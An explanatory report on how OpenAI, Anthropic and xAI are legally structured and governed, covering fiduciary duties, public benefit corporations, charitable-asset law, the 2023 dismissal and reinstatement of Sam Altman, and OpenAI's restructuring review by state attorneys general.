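# How nonprofit and hybrid AI developers are governed and held to account

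## The legal forms and the duties that come with them

Most companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence are ordinary businesses that exist to make money for their shareholders. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of the nonprofit's safety index of eight developers, lists five simply as for-profit companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have less usual arrangements. A charity controls OpenAI's business. At Anthropic, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the directors. Both businesses' charters name a public purpose alongside profit.

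The founders of both companies thought AI might become immensely powerful, and they did not want profit alone to determine how people built and used it. They also came to need very large sums from investors, who expect a return. How far a legal structure can hold a company to a purpose that costs its investors money depends on what its directors must do and who can sue them if they fail. In the United States, these rules come mainly from state law, above all that of Delaware, where both companies are chartered.

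Every corporation has a board of directors, and each director has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to serve a given purpose or group with care and loyalty. The legal forms differ mainly in which purpose or group directors must serve.

### Nonprofit corporations

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018), a chapter of the handbook that state attorneys general publish on their own powers, gives the central rule that a nonprofit may not issue stock, pay dividends to investors or distribute profits to the people who control it. Lawyers call this the nondistribution constraint. A nonprofit may still earn a profit. A hospital, for example, may end the year with a surplus as long as it spends the surplus on its purpose. A nonprofit may also pay its staff well, provided the pay is reasonable for the work,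 though Carlson and Calder acknowledge that no clear line separates a generous salary from a disguised distribution of profit.

The corporation's charter states its purpose. The purpose is charitable if it serves the public or a broad part of it, rather than particular people. Medical research and the relief of poverty are examples. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. Property that a charity holds for such a purpose is a charitable asset, and it must still be used for that purpose even if the charity reorganises. To be exempt from federal tax, a charity must apply separately to the Internal Revenue Service. A board that later ignores the conditions of the exemption may also breach its duties under state law.

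Carlson and Calder divide those duties into three. Care means making informed decisions and asking the questions a prudent person would ask. Loyalty means putting the nonprofit's interests ahead of one's own. If a charity wants to buy chips from a supplier that one of its directors partly owns, for example, the model statute that most states have adopted in some version allows the purchase only if the director discloses the interest, the price is fair and a majority of the disinterested directors approve. Obedience means following the law, the governing documents and the mission. This last duty does little to constrain directors of an ordinary company, because its charter usually permits any lawful business. It matters more in a charity, where a director who abandons the mission fails in this duty even if the organisation becomes richer.

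The business judgment rule protects directors of both charities and companies. A court will not overturn their decision merely because it turned out badly, if they acted with ordinary prudence and reasonably believed they were serving the corporation.

A charity may own or control a business. The business can sell shares to investors and pay them dividends, which the charity cannot do, and the charity spends whatever it receives from the business on its purpose. If the charity holds the right to appoint and remove the business's directors, it controls the business even when other people own most of the value. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI, has this kind of control. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, the foundation held about a quarter of the business after the 2025 reorganisation,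 slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, but kept the power to name and remove the business's board.

That arrangement creates two boards with different duties. The charity's directors are responsible for its mission, while the business's directors owe the duties that the law sets for its legal form. If the charity objects to what the business's directors do, its main remedy is to replace them. The same people may sit on both boards, and they then have to keep track of which duty they are performing.

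### Who can enforce the duties

Shareholders hold an ordinary company to account by electing its directors, selling their shares, or suing over a breach of duty. They have a strong reason to pay attention because their own money is at stake. In young technology companies, the most influential shareholders are usually venture capital firms. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how these firms demand board seats as a condition of investing and often hold most of the votes as a group, which gives them a say in hiring and firing the chief executive, in the budget, and in any sale of the company.

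A charity has no shareholders to lose money when its directors stray from the mission, and the people it exists to help are too many and too scattered to act as its owners. In a case about whether members of a church could sue over its affairs, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (1997) explained that a named beneficiary of a private trust can go to court to enforce it. Where a trust serves a broader community, the legislature has given that task to the attorney general, the state's chief law officer. The reason for the rule is clear when the beneficiary is "all of humanity", because a court could not practically let everyone sue.

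English courts of chancery began enforcing charitable trusts in the fifteenth century, and the attorney general gradually became their main guardian. The legal scholar Brody, in the *Indiana Law Journal*, cites a 1959 Kentucky decision that traces the attorney general's power to the English doctrine that the king supervised charities as a kind of parent of the nation and acted through his attorney general. American states inherited the idea and later wrote it into statutes. Carlson and Calder report that in most states only the attorney general has standing, the legal right to bring a claim, over misused charitable funds.

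Under the model statute, an attorney general can stop acts that fall outside the charity's purpose, remove directors, ask a court to appoint a receiver and even seek to dissolve the corporation. Many states also require a charity to give notice before it merges or sells significant assets. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose OpenAI's first restructuring plan, rests much of its case on these powers. It argues that the two officials could protect OpenAI's purpose on the public's behalf because a charity was in charge, and that they would lose that ability if a charity were no longer in charge.

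Brody observes, however, that few attorneys general have the money or the inclination to enforce charity law aggressively. A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer that state intervention over corporate charters "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. The office hired a Manhattan law firm and an investment bank to support its own staff in the OpenAI talks. Federal oversight has also weakened. According to Carlson and Calder, the tax authority examines fewer exempt organisations than it used to, and its budget for this work has not kept pace with their number.

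### Public benefit corporations

Delaware's legislature created the public benefit corporation, or PBC, in 2013. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a note by the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be. A PBC is a for-profit company that issues shares, may pay dividends and can be sold to the highest bidder. It differs from an ordinary company in the goals its directors must pursue.

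The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek to increase its value over the long term for the benefit of the shareholders. They may look after employees, customers or the public, but only as a means to that end. Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, in the chapter that the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out, replaces this single aim with a balance. The board must manage the company in a way that balances:

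- the financial interests of the shareholders;
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the specific public benefit that the company's charter names.

The statute does not set how much weight a director must give each interest. A guide by Practical Law (2020) points out that the named benefit has no priority over the other interests, so a director who served only that benefit would misread the duty, as would one who ignored it. The benefit can also be very broad. Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company's named benefit is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A director could cite those words to support releasing a model early, so that people gain from it, or holding it back.

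A PBC must give its shareholders a statement, at least once every two years, on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, reports facts against those standards, and assesses the company's success itself. The statute does not require a company to publish the statement or seek certification from a third party, though a company can bind itself to do either in its charter or bylaws.

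Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so a patient whom a PBC's medicine was meant to help cannot sue its board for neglecting the mission. The law also gives directors a safe harbour from such claims. It deems a director to have satisfied the duty to balance if the director was informed, had no personal stake in the decision and did not choose a course that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

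Until a case involving MPower Financing in 2026, it was hard to know how much protection that gave. MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, had to show $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 and could not raise it. Two investment funds, which already held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its shares, offered $20 million on condition that they could turn the debt into shares at about $2 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The deal would give the funds nearly 85% of the company. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one, and some of the shareholders sued.

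In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must try to get the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) held that PBC directors have no such duty, because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict their duty to balance interests. Cook did not need to decide whether a court might still ask if the directors had balanced those interests reasonably, because the safe harbour disposed of the case. The shareholders conceded that the committee was disinterested. Their complaint that it was poorly informed concerned only the search for a better price, which relates to just one of the three interests. They also could not claim that no sensible person would have approved the deal, a test that Cook read as requiring something close to giving the company's property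 away for nothing.

Under the ruling, the board of an AI developer organized as a PBC could turn down the highest bid for the company because it judged the bidder reckless, without fear of breaching its duties under *Revlon*. The rest of the opinion gives less reason to hope that the balancing duty will restrain a board. The shareholders argued late in the case that nothing in the record showed any balancing. Cook answered that they had to allege facts and could have demanded the company's books beforehand. Shareholders who obtained minutes in which the board never discussed the public benefit might get further. Even then, under another part of section 365, a failure to balance without a conflict of interest does not count as bad faith in deciding whether directors must pay damages, unless the charter provides otherwise.

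This is a single trial court decision on a complaint about money. No shareholder in the case argued that the board had put profit ahead of the students. An AI developer's critics would want to bring that kind of claim, which remains untested. On present evidence, the PBC form allows directors to put safety before profit but puts very little pressure on them to do so.

A PBC resembles a charity less than its name suggests. Its assets are not charitable assets, its profits may go to investors, and the attorney general does not supervise it as a charity. Delaware also bars nonprofit corporations without shareholders from merging with a PBC, so a charity cannot become one through a merger.

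Anthropic adds a purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to its PBC. The trustees of a purpose trust must use what they hold to achieve a stated purpose, not to benefit named people. Anthropic's trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors.

### The forms that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have had

OpenAI began in 2015 solely as a nonprofit corporation. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) recounts that in March 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit would direct and which would be legally obliged to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Investors in this capped-profit company could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group PBC. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the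 nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, remained in control and that the two bodies shared the same mission. Anthropic has been a Delaware PBC from the start. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. The company has changed legal form twice and gave up its public purpose the second time.

| Developer | From | Legal form | Public purpose in the charter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Nonprofit corporation | Yes, and no other |
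| OpenAI | 2019 | Nonprofit corporation controlling a capped-profit company | Yes, with limited profit for investors |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Nonprofit corporation (OpenAI Foundation) controlling OpenAI Group PBC | Yes, beside profit in the PBC |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Delaware PBC | Yes, beside profit |
| xAI | March 2023 | Ordinary Nevada corporation | No |
| xAI | April 2023 | Nevada benefit corporation | Yes, beside profit |
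| xAI | May 2024 | Ordinary for-profit corporation; a subsidiary of SpaceX since February 2026 | No |

xAI filed ordinary for-profit articles on 9 March 2023, according to Nevada's business register (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). The Future of Life Institute, drawing on research by the legal nonprofit LASST, reports that xAI amended its charter in April 2023 to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". It amended the charter again in May 2024 to drop that status. While xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada law required it to publish a yearly report on its impact, a stricter rule than Delaware's, as The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* noted.

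xAI did not announce the change, which became public only in August 2025. It sued OpenAI in November 2024 and described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation, and it repeated that description as late as May 2025. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, from February 2025, also counted xAI among the companies that had adopted the form. By February 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing xAI as a subsidiary of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026). At the 2026 trial of his own claims against OpenAI, Musk testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

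A Delaware PBC can leave the form nearly as easily. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* records that an existing company originally needed approval from 90% of each class of its shares to become a PBC, and a PBC needed two-thirds to stop being one. The legislature lowered the vote for entry to a simple majority in 2020, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The current statute doesn't require a special vote for exit either, so the general rule for charter amendments applies, under which the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares approves it. A company can set a higher threshold in its charter. Charitable assets are harder to release, because the people who run a charity cannot vote to free them from their charitable purpose.

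### A profitable but risky release

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can release it today. Its testers estimate a 1 in 200 chance that criminals will use the model to shut down a large part of a country's power grid. Three more months of work would remove the danger, but a rival would get to market first and the company would lose $1 billion in profit. An attack would cost the company $20 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and everyone else $400 billion. No law forbids the release. These numbers are invented, and real boards never have estimates this precise.

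A director of an ordinary company compares the $1 billion with the company's own expected loss, which is one two-hundredth of $20 billion, or $100 million. On those figures, the release is worth more to the shareholders than the delay. The expected loss to everyone else is $2 billion, but the director counts it only to the extent that it affects the company. The director may still vote to wait, but the reason must be that waiting serves the company's value. For example, the director may believe that a reputation for caution will make the company more valuable in the long run, and a court would respect that judgment.

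Under the PBC statute alone, a director must weigh the $2 billion in its own right, along with the public benefit named in the charter. A director can therefore justify waiting, even if certain that the shareholders will never recover their $1 billion, but is not required to wait. The safe harbour would very probably protect a board that studied the risk, had no conflict of interest and then chose not to wait.

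For a director of a charity that controls the developer, the lost profit matters only as money the charity could have spent on its mission, and only the charity's share counts. The director has to decide which course better serves the purpose in the charter. That could still be to release, if the director honestly believed that a more careless rival would otherwise set the pace for the industry. If the better course is to wait and the directors of the business refuse, the charity can replace them. The trustees of a purpose trust like Anthropic's have no vote on the release, but they use their judgment in choosing the directors who do.

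Suppose one of the charity's directors votes for release because of a private stake in the business. That breaches the duty of loyalty, and the attorney general can sue the director on the public's behalf. If a PBC's director did the same, the claim would belong to the shareholders, who would have little reason to sue because they gained $1 billion from the vote.

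## Nonprofit control of a capped-profit company: OpenAI from 2019 to 2023

Until 2019 OpenAI was a charity that depended on gifts and grants. Its leaders had come to believe that the most capable AI systems would be those trained with the most computing power, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computers and staff. Donors were unlikely to give that much, and a nonprofit cannot issue shares, so OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the charity to offer stakes to investors and employees.

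### How the capped-profit company worked

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners receive a share of the returns but have no role in management. OpenAI's investors and employees became limited partners. The general partner was a company wholly owned by the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's board controlled the business. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, the legal scholars Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) infer from the nonprofit's tax filings that its own interest in the partnership was 50% or less.

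Microsoft later invested through a further company at the bottom of the chain. By 2023 the main entities, from top to bottom, were:

- OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit;
- OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit owned and used to manage the companies below;
- OpenAI LP, in which employees and other investors held their interests;
- OpenAI Global, LLC, in which OpenAI LP held the majority and Microsoft 49%.

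The nonprofit's directors could appoint and dismiss the chief executive. A majority of them could also add or remove directors, as *Non-profit motives* describes. They alone decided when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, and declaring it would end Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Investors had no vote on any of these matters. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* that OpenAI should perhaps have thought harder about how much power a nonprofit's board has with no shareholders to answer to.

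A for-profit company would not normally put a charity's mission ahead of its investors, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI made this a contractual duty in the company's operating agreement. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Large purple boxes at the top of the papers warned that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. The operating agreement for Microsoft's part of the corporate chain advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence arrived.

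OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a stake in the partnership at any time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay money out. OpenAI put no such limits on its staff, whom it hoped to attract with "startup-like equity".

The cap limited how much each investor could receive. For the first investors, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, the limit was 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million. If it earned $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

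An investor below the cap gained from every extra dollar of profit, as an ordinary shareholder does. The cap therefore did little to reduce the pressure for profit unless OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history. The cap determined who would receive any profits above it, and the nonprofit's board was responsible for restraining the business before returns reached that level.

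OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different limits. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated those limits with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". With a cap of nine times, the same $10 million could return at most $90 million. But The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the 100-times cap rise. The 2025 recapitalization removed the limits altogether, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains.

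### The removal and return of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman, the board's chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent and held no equity in OpenAI. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

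On 16 November Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They also removed Brockman as chair. The next day OpenAI (2023) published the board's explanation that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The statement gave no example. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board, learned of the decision about a minute before the public did, Fortune (2023) reported.

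Brockman resigned from OpenAI. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. That night, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new AI research team. Nadella was also willing to hire every other OpenAI employee.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that the board reinstate Altman and resign. In the letter, which the Sun Journal quoted, they called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

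Many of the signatories had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing a sale of existing shares that would value the business at $80 billion to $90 billion, and Aprill and colleagues cite a press report, published the day after the announcement, that the sale was in jeopardy.

On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost "a single employee". Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when the review ended.

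Taylor and Summers oversaw that review and hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement had given their reasons accurately and that they had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

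Those findings deserve some caution because the two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary of the report (OODA Loop, 2024). Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION*, 2024).

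### Was the board's control empty?

Writing a few weeks after the crisis, Aprill and colleagues thought Altman had amassed so much power "that he was in charge and not the board". On this view, the board had a legal right to dismiss him, but OpenAI could do little without its researchers, who were free to resign, or the computing power that Microsoft supplied. If both went with Altman, the directors would be left with an organization that could barely operate. A board in that position cannot realistically use its right to dismiss the chief executive, and a chief executive who knows this has little reason to fear it.

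The board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive. No court or investor overturned the dismissal, and WilmerHale accepted that the directors had the authority to make it. More support came from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which ended when a judge adopted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and one of Musk's expert witnesses, told the jury that choosing and assessing the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board, which may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

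It is harder to say whether the staff would really have left, because none of them had to, and signing a letter is a much smaller step than resigning. But the threat was believable because Microsoft had offered the signatories jobs together, with plenty of computing power, under the leaders they wanted. Murati feared a less orderly exit. She asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. OpenAI would have struggled to replace even a few hundred people.

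The evidence that Microsoft would have withdrawn computing power is weaker. OpenAI did depend on Microsoft. Semafor reported that OpenAI's contract barred it from taking its technology to the few other cloud companies large enough to train such models. But Nadella said publicly on 17 and 19 November that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership, and he made no public threat to cut OpenAI off. Microsoft was in a strong position because it could manage without OpenAI. It already had rights to the existing technology and could hire the people who would build later models.

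Destroying the company would also not necessarily have been a failure for the board, because the directors of a charity must serve its mission, which can outlast a business. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Sutskever, testifying in 2025, recalled a meeting at which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be contrary to the mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but did not think they existed in November 2023.

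By Sutskever's account, the directors also talked that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which seven former leaders of OpenAI had founded, and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge of the combined company. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got nothing. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

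If the board had held firm without a merger, much of OpenAI's work would probably have continued inside Microsoft. The same people would have worked there, with rights to much of the same technology, under directors who answered to shareholders. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the letter because she feared this outcome and expected Microsoft to care less about safety. The law of charitable assets offered little protection against it, because an attorney general can stop a charity from giving away its property, but nobody can order its researchers to stay.

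The board's control was therefore real but fragile. The board could keep it after a dismissal only if enough of the staff accepted the decision, or at least waited to hear the reasons, before Microsoft offered them jobs.

### What the directors got wrong

A better-prepared board might have met those conditions. WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable and did not warn key stakeholders, make a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond. They expected the dismissal to ease problems among the managers and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, the chair, was not on the video call in which the others dismissed Altman. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

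The directors' evidence was also less reliable than it looked. Sutskever had accused Altman, in a 52-page memo to them, of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. One concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model that Altman had allegedly tried to release without an internal safety review. Sutskever admitted under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Schizer told the jury that no board should tolerate such conduct, but had to assume in answering that the allegation was true.

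The board therefore needed Murati to support its decision, but it had made her interim chief executive without making sure that she would. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her complaints had influenced the directors. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realise that her choice would help to decide the outcome. Murati did not withdraw the complaints. In testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. But she described her concerns as purely about management, which is a weaker criticism than saying that Altman had to go.

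The former directors have explained why they moved so fast and told so few people. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). For example, she said that Altman lied to other directors to try to force her off the board after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's (Fortune, 2024). McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

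Directors who believed this had a reason to keep the plan secret, because they expected Altman to fight back if he learned of it. Sutskever kept the memo from him for the same reason. If they were right about him, the notice and hearing that WilmerHale found missing might have ended the attempt before the vote. Altman rejects their account. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed "misunderstandings."

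The directors said little even after the dismissal was public, when secrecy could no longer explain their silence. On Sunday they issued another statement, which again complained in general terms of Altman's lack of transparency. By then, McCauley testified, they were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The staff had heard a vivid story from people they knew and almost nothing from the board. With a documented case, a committed successor and an early conversation with Microsoft, the directors would have had a much better chance of making the dismissal last. They might still have failed, because no explanation would have removed the staff's interest in the share sale or Microsoft's interest in the technology.

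### Employees who own part of the company

OpenAI's 2019 rules largely kept directors free of financial conflicts of interest but created such conflicts throughout the workforce. During the 2023 crisis, the three independent directors had no equity, while many employees were hoping to sell shares. Bringing Altman back was the most likely way to save the sale. Aprill and colleagues observe that the employees' letter might have meant more if its signatories had not had an interest in selling their shares.

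Money was not everyone's motive. Campbell signed out of concern for safety. Sutskever told the jury that the aim was to save the company from destruction, and had earlier denied worrying about losing equity, though his stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to ABC7 News. In the letter, the signatories accused the directors of undermining "our mission and company". An employee could sincerely believe that and also want the share sale to go ahead. Since either motive was a reason to sign, the count of 747 cannot show how many people would have signed if they had expected Altman's return to make their shares worth less.

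Within a few days, OpenAI's employees became a more powerful check on its board than any regulator or court had been. But they used that power against the one body whose job was to put the mission ahead of profit. Only a dispute in which the staff demanded something that lowered the value of their own shares would show whether they would also defend the mission against the business.

Their success also changed who supervised OpenAI. Campbell told the jury she had worried about the new directors because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

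## Charitable assets and the attorney general's power over a conversion

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The nonprofit would instead hold shares in the business and become a large grant-making charity. An ordinary company could have made such a change with a shareholder vote, but because OpenAI, Inc. was a charity, its directors had to answer to the attorneys general of Delaware and of California, where it has its headquarters.

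### How the law binds a charity's property

The law holds a charity to its stated purpose, even when it wants to support another good cause. A California appeals court applied this rule in 1977 to Queen of Angels, a Los Angeles nonprofit that had leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The court held that the charity's articles of incorporation required it to run a hospital. Not For Private Gain (2025), the coalition that opposed OpenAI's plan, quoted the court's remark that the issue was "not the desirability of the new use".

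When a charitable purpose becomes unlawful or impossible, a court can redirect the property to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy pres. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts* (2023) forbids changes to a charitable trust's purpose except through set procedures of this kind. That statute covers trusts, and OpenAI is a corporation, but the Delaware Supreme Court put similar limits on charitable corporations in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). It held that the people who control a charitable corporation have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A transaction that clearly threatens the goals or the assets is not binding, even if directors with no personal stake approved it.

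Charities may still sell property, but the proceeds must serve the same purpose, so the usual question is whether the charity got full value. A cancer charity that sells an office block at a fair price loses nothing it needs. The case is harder when a charity sells the asset it uses to pursue its purpose, because even a fair price may leave it unable to carry out that purpose.

### What an attorney general can do

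California's main statute on charitable assets is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. Section 12598 of the California Government Code (2024), part of the act, gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting those assets and entitles the office to recover its reasonable costs, including experts' fees, from the defendants in an enforcement action. Under section 12588 of the same code, the attorney general can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its stated purposes, and can order people to produce documents and answer questions under oath.

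Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code requires only that a charity give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of substantially all its assets outside the usual course of its activities. Section 5914, a stricter rule that the legislature added in 1996, requires nonprofit health facilities to get the attorney general's written consent before they transfer a material amount of their assets to a for-profit company.

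Delaware leaves more to its judges. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* lists no defined rule on notice or review of a charity's asset sales. The attorney general relies on a common-law duty to protect charities' beneficiaries, which the Court of Chancery restated in a case about a charity's disputed board election (Delaware Courts, 2026). The attorney general can also ask that court to revoke a corporation's charter if the corporation abuses its powers, under the Delaware Code (2023). As in California, a separate statute covers health care. When a nonprofit health-care business converts, the attorney general makes the initial estimate of how much of its market value belongs to the public, and the court must approve the figure.

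Because OpenAI ran no hospitals, no statute in California or Delaware plainly required it to obtain the attorney general's consent. An attorney general who objected would have had to persuade a judge. It was also uncertain how far California's law reached into the affairs of a Delaware charity, though OpenAI chose not to contest this while negotiating with both offices. But a lawsuit takes time, and OpenAI had accepted money on condition that it restructure soon. The threat of a long case therefore gave the two attorneys general more leverage than their formal powers suggest.

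### Blue Cross of California

The best-known precedents come from the 1990s, when many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit businesses. *Charities Regulation 101*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General, defines such a conversion as the sale of all or a substantial part of a charity's assets to a for-profit entity.

In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public for more than $500 million. It kept the rest and argued that it owed the public nothing extra, because it was still a nonprofit and had not converted. The state's Department of Corporations, which licensed health plans, eventually disagreed. Under the plan the department approved in 1996, two new foundations received assets worth more than $3 billion to spend on Californians'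 health.

The Blue Cross case closely resembles OpenAI's in one respect. Blue Cross still controlled its subsidiary when the state began to press it, so a charity's continued control did not end the argument over what it owed the public. But an insurer's purpose is relatively easy to serve with money, because a foundation can pay for clinics and vaccines without owning an insurance company. It is much less obvious that a foundation can use money to make artificial general intelligence turn out well.

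### The plan to end nonprofit control

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of OpenAI's intentions, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation, valued by independent advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

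OpenAI's main reason for converting was financial. Investors found its capped-profit interests unfamiliar, and some had insisted on terms that would release them from funding commitments, or return their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, estimated that OpenAI might have had to repay $26.6 billion. OpenAI also complained that its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Not For Private Gain replied that the board could already consider investors whenever that served the mission, and that the nonprofit was in charge so that the board could not favour them at the mission's expense.

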